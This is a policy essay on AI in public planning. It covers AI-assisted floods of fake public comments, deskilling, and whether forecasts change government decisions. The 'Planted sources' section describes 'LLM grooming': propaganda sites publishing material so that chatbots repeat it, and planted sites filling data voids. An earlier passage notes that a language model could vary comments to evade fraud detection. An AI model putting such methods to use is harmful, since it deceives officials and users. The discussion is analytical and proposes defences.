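It can be easier to fake public opinion than to change it. In June 2025, the board of the Los Angeles area's air quality agency voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The board normally gets only a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaign platform. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

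The agency's security team suspected that some of the emails were fake. It contacted about 175 of the supposed senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied. Two had sent or approved their messages, and three said they knew nothing about the emails sent in their names.

This shows little more than that some residents disowned messages sent in their names. Even if the five who replied had been a random sample, the true share of false messages could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and people who reply to such an inquiry may not be typical. CiviClick's chief executive denied that AI wrote the letters and suggested that the three who disowned them might have forgotten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

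The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* also describes other pressures. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board acted against gas appliances, and a court had struck down a gas ban in Berkeley. The consultant who ran the email campaign said almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules.

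The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes similar complaints elsewhere. Ten San Francisco Bay Area residents denied sending emails about clean air rules that a campaign had sent through another platform, Speak4. Officials in North Carolina checked messages supporting a gas pipeline and found that some of the supposed senders knew nothing about them. These cases are good evidence that someone used people's names without permission, but weaker evidence of how much of the text AI wrote.

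Both the attempt and its result are clearer in a British case. In late 2023 the government asked the public about restrictions on smoking and vaping, and received 118,756 responses. Officials classified 90,835 of them as fraudulent, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). The data did not match how a person would move through the online form, and many identical responses had arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses.

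According to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*, all but two of the false responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while 79.6% of the valid ones supported them. If every respondent answered the question about restrictions, counting the false responses would have cut support to about 19%. Officials removed them before the analysis, and a ban on disposable vapes took effect in June 2025. Researchers do not know who organised the campaign. The news report attributes the false responses to AI, but the government calls them only "bots", and a simple program could have sent them.

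A language model could avoid the mistakes that exposed this campaign. It could word each comment differently, and a program could send them slowly from many addresses. Tools that sort comments by theme would then count each one as a separate person's opinion.

California responded with a law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The law, *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026), forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than a person normally would. The law is too new to have results. According to a California State Assembly analysis, two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, arguing that it created barriers to taking part without seriously addressing fraud.

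Checking identities can also deter people from commenting. A clerk who fears her employer might not criticise it on a website that requires her name and address. One remedy in Planning Magazine is to verify people first and then let them comment anonymously. Chris Schmitz, a researcher interviewed in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), suggests limiting each citizen to one submission. This would stop one person from posing as thousands, though an organised campaign could still give thousands of real people the same text.

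The region could protect itself more simply by reading comments only for arguments and local knowledge, and measuring support with a random sample of residents, since a campaign that sends 20,000 emails cannot add anyone to that sample.

### Planted sources

Someone who wants to influence a planning aid can also publish material for it to find. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people may ever read most of these articles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* calls the practice "LLM grooming" and describes its purpose as a "potential intent", since the articles do not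 prove why anyone published them.

Estimates of the effect differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) brought the report wide attention. *LLMs grooming or data voids* objects that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, used obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that labelled it disinformation.

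The researchers ran their own test in April 2025, asking four chatbots 13 questions several times in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim. Most of the other answers citing the network warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to disinformation, but about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

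Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that reputable sources had not covered. The researchers call these gaps "data voids" and conclude that they, rather than deliberate planting, explain most of the problem. But planting would work best in these gaps, and the researchers accept that people can create them on purpose. The test was small and the chatbots it used are now old, so neither 5% nor 33% is a good estimate for a current planning aid.

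Planners ask many questions that few reputable sources cover. Perhaps three web pages discuss clerical jobs in the invented region, compared with thousands on the war in Ukraine. An employers' association could put up ten websites saying that a software tax had destroyed jobs in similar places, and a search tool might find little else. The tool may not filter out such material by itself, since the forecasting model in the earlier test usually treated the misleading articles as true.

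Limiting a tool to approved sources would keep out most planted pages, but it would also keep out the local news story that first reports a lapsed contract. The region could instead let the tool search widely and require a second, independent source for any claim that would change a decision. Ten websites that repeat one press release would count as one source. *LLMs grooming or data voids* also recommends filling the gaps with reliable information. For example, the region could publish its own employment figures so that AI tools, and the people who check them, could find reliable data.

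## Does better analysis lead to better action?

Suppose the region has sound sources and a well-calibrated forecast, and the analysis supports retraining clerks two years before the job cuts begin. The clerks benefit only if the region then retrains them. AI planning aids mainly address a lack of knowledge, but plans can also fail because leaders do not want to act (will), because whoever acts pays for benefits that go to others (incentive), or because nobody has the staff or money (capacity).

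As a hypothetical example, if planners find a good policy for 60 of every 100 problems and carry out 30% of those policies, 18 problems get a good policy. An AI tool that helped them find one for 90 problems would raise that number to 27. Carrying out 60% of the policies, without improving the analysis, would raise it to 36.

### Climate change and COVID-19

Advocates of AI tools, including Qureshi, cite the decades in which institutions ignored climate scientists and the poor response to early warnings about COVID-19.

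Lack of knowledge explains little of the delay in acting on climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which advises governments on the science, warned in 1990 that human emissions would heat the planet. But a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets a small share of the benefit, much of which comes after its current leaders have left office. The five towns that could share a college have the same problem, and a more accurate forecast of the college's benefits would not solve it.

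Climate science has still been worth paying for. The UK government's *Economic benefit realisation evaluation of Met Office Hadley Centre Climate Programme* values the programme's work from 2018 to 2021 at £1.9 billion or more, about 33 times its cost. Estimates like this depend heavily on assumptions about what people would have done without the science. The programme produces national climate projections and supports official risk assessments. A council could use these projections to decide how high to build a sea wall, and its own residents would get most of the benefit.

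Britain's early response to COVID-19 failed in several ways. In November 2025 a public inquiry concluded that the government had done "too little, too late", according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. One failure was of knowledge. *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025) quotes the finding that governments "failed to appreciate the scale of the threat". Another failure was of will. In February 2020 the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term break, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of the emergency committee, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

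Modelling reported by RNZ (2025) suggests that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of the total. A forecasting tool might have shown ministers how fast the virus would spread, but they would still have had to meet and discuss it. Leaders also have an incentive to wait, because early restrictions do obvious harm and, if they work, people may think the danger was exaggerated.

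### Cities that tested their own messages

Governments often don't act on good evidence, even about things that are cheap and easy to change, which suggests that lack of knowledge isn't the main obstacle. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied 73 randomised trials in which 30 American cities tested "nudges", here meaning small changes to the messages a city sends out. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that the cities adopted 25% of the nudges whose estimated effect was negative.

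The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had altered an existing message or created a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A city that improves its yearly tax reminder can send the improved version next year, but someone has to keep sending a new letter. Plans for diffuse problems require much bigger changes, which more people can block, though such plans also get more attention from leaders.

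The British government has noticed the same gap. Its Evaluation Task Force is shifting its focus from getting evaluations done to making sure they influence decisions.

### Official forecasts with few readers

American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020, in which staff traded points instead of money. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the agencies' ordinary reports. Yet according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), finished reports cited this market and a related forecasting project only about twice a year. The researchers asked 25 people who knew the projects how such efforts could become permanent, and sorted the obstacles raised in the answers.

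| Obstacle | Share who raised it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Too little awareness of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Methods that people could not follow | 8% |

No office had the job of getting the forecasts used, and this was much of the bureaucratic problem. The National Intelligence Council took on the market, then returned it to the research agency that had helped launch it. That agency decided that running a finished system was not its role. Analysts also had a reason to avoid the market, because numerical forecasts would leave a record of their mistakes.

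One interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Some choices do, such as the region's decision between a small and a large retraining scheme, which changed at 37.5%. An official has to work out that threshold before the forecast becomes useful.

Most of the interviewees had links to forecasting projects, and their opinions are weak evidence of what caused the neglect. They do suggest that AI may not fix it. An AI forecaster is quick to use and can explain its reasoning, but few interviewees blamed the neglect on difficulty of use or unclear methods.

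Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cited the British government's forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, as evidence that change was possible. In the platform's first year, 1,300 people made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* reports that the platform has since ended, though its work may resume at a London think tank. In May 2025 RAND (2025) still wanted its public forecasting programme to become the world leader on policy questions. RAND has since closed the programme, after collecting 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions.

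A programme can close for reasons that have little to do with its usefulness, such as a budget cut. Some forecasts do reach people who want them. Ingber describes Glimt, a Swedish site where citizens answer questions from Ukrainian officials. The head of Cultivate Labs, a company that builds forecasting platforms, says the answers go into some of Ukraine's intelligence analysis.

It may matter whether forecasters ask officials which questions to answer. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, an essay by a former British Treasury official, argues that forecasters give precise answers to questions nobody in government has asked, while senior officials often do not know which risks to examine. It adds that a minister's staff may send back a briefing as too technical if it contains a raw percentage. The essay's author now runs a forecasting organisation that holds workshops for officials, and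 so has an interest in this diagnosis.

AI forecasting companies sell most readily to people who can profit from small gains in accuracy. A founder of Preseen told The Straits Times that hedge funds are the quickest buyers. Its rival Mantic has worked for the British government. Mantic does not name its clients, according to Inc. Russia, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether its forecasts have changed a public decision.

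Britain's official economic forecasts do affect decisions, because they are part of the budget process. The Office for Budget Responsibility, an independent body, publishes them twice a year, and ministers set taxes and spending with them in mind. It also publishes reviews of its own errors, such as the *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). The region could require its budget papers to include a forecast of clerical jobs and explain any departure from it. In the American interviews, 60% of people supported a rule like this for intelligence reports. Others feared that analysts would treat it as a formality.

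### Whether a good record would win trust

Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that many policies persist although no expert who has considered them honestly supports them. Adding one more expert who opposes them, even an AI system, may therefore change nothing. He also said that some people who build or invest in AI repeat false claims that a chatbot would quickly correct if they asked.

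He is hopeful about the longer run. He thinks experts lost public trust by making some very bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and that people might gradually come to rely on AI systems if those systems make some very good calls over the next several years. A well-known AI product is also easier to cite than an unknown human forecaster, and people may suspect it less of political bias, though a model can have a slant that its users fail to notice.

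Alexander found it hard to take such advice himself. He asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. His movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty, and he did not give up hope, reasoning that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate.

That may be a good reason, and a 1% chance can be worth pursuing if success would be valuable enough. But a minister could use the same reason to set aside any unwelcome forecast about a diffuse problem, because most such forecasts fall outside the systems' track record. Ministers could also make the opposite mistake. If a system became trusted for predicting elections, they might also believe its estimate of what a tax on automation would do, even though estimating a policy's effects is a different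 skill.

### When software does the planning

A scenario planner told Forethought that doing a scenario exercise is often more valuable than its output, and warned about letting software do it. Decision-makers could lose the skill of imagining different futures, feel more remote from future generations, and consider fewer options because people with local knowledge would no longer take part. The training that many British officials receive in these methods could also come to look like a needless expense. The planner does not think these risks rule out using software.

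Studies of other tasks give the objection some support. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. This suggests that even experienced people can get worse at doing a task unaided once they have had help with it. However, something else may have changed at the same time, and spotting growths is very different from imagining a region in 2040.

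Teams forecast better than individuals, which suggests that working together also helps. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* argues that the real benefit comes when two people in a room discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart. If both had read the same AI forecast instead, they might never have learned that they disagreed. The chatbot users in the start-up experiment felt less ownership of their lists, and officials who felt the same about a plan could be less willing to act on it.

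None of this research tested whether officials who write their own scenarios go on to make better decisions. The objection to AI-written scenarios also applies to those written by other people. The British Government Office for Science has produced five scenarios about AI to help departments test their policies (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). A department that only reads them misses the exercise of writing its own. The region's officials could keep most of the benefit by writing down their own expectations, comparing them, and then asking an AI tool what they had missed.

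### A government that needs fewer people

Lost skill would do more harm if it also weakened people's influence over the government. Kulveit and colleagues, writing about gradual disempowerment, argue that states stay responsive partly because they depend on people. Those people include officials, who apply rules with some discretion and can question or refuse an order. Politicians may come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. People would still hold office and vote, but few might understand the decisions well enough to challenge them.

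The region could make its own problem worse. Suppose it uses AI to plan for the loss of clerical jobs and cuts its planning office from 40 people to ten. It saves money but loses 30 people who might have noticed that the plan was wrong. If it then replaces consultations with simulated residents, it has less contact with real ones. *How AI will reshape government analysis*, a blog post from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, includes a scenario in which ministers query AI systems directly and analysts write fewer reports.

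Expectations can speed this up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the skill, which makes replacing them more attractive. A student who expects ministers to consult AI has less reason to become a policy analyst.

So far this is a theory, and no one has measured a case of it. Replacing the staff of a planning office would also reduce a state's dependence on its people only slightly, while no longer needing their taxes would reduce it far more. And governments that need their citizens less don't always stop serving them. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, which is a reason to strengthen the institutions that protect people's influence before AI replaces much of their work.

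The main reply is again to give many people access to the tools. Qureshi would also help key institutions use them, and Forethought hopes the tools will help individuals make decisions in their own interests. The region's elected council could rerun the government's forecast with different assumptions, and a union could use the same tool to find the weakest step in the plan.

This would let more people criticise a plan. To influence it, they would also need a way to make the government respond, such as a vote, a lawsuit or a strike, and a strike is a weaker threat once employers no longer need the strikers. The region could publish the assumptions behind its forecasts and let the council withhold money until officials answered its objections in writing.

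### Evidence from real plans

It is unclear whether any field study has shown that AI-assisted planning improves the outcome of a diffuse problem. The closest evidence is about how officials use the tools, or about analysis that did not rely on AI planning aids.

One British government platform uses AI to analyse global supply chains. The Department for Business and Trade's *Global Supply Chains Intelligence Programme* credits the team behind it with informing major policy decisions and saving the government millions. The department made this claim when announcing that the team had won an award, and did not compare the results with what would have happened otherwise. Nesta, a British charity, has piloted Policy Atlas, an AI tool that finds and summarises evidence about policies, with 40 users at the health department. According to Kanders (2026), *What are the most impactful use cases for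 AI in policymaking?*, Nesta assessed the tool through usage data, messages and short interviews. Nesta could learn from these whether officials found the tool helpful, but not whether patients were better off. The evaluation of the Met Office programme did estimate benefits to the public, but that programme's work was climate science.

A trial that measured outcomes would have to be large. Suppose 60 regions are losing clerical jobs, and the national government gives an AI planning aid to 30 of them, chosen at random. Two years later, it compares the share of dismissed clerks who have found work in the two groups. If the standard deviation of that share across regions is normally 10 percentage points, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 10 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 2.6 points. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about seven points, but would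 probably miss an effect of two or three points.

Tracking decisions would cost less than a trial of 60 regions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that American intelligence agencies review how forecasts influenced decisions and what happened as a result. The region's officials could likewise record their plans before consulting the tool, then compare them with what they did. If the tool had changed no decisions after a year, the region would know without a trial that the tool's advice was not helping the clerks.
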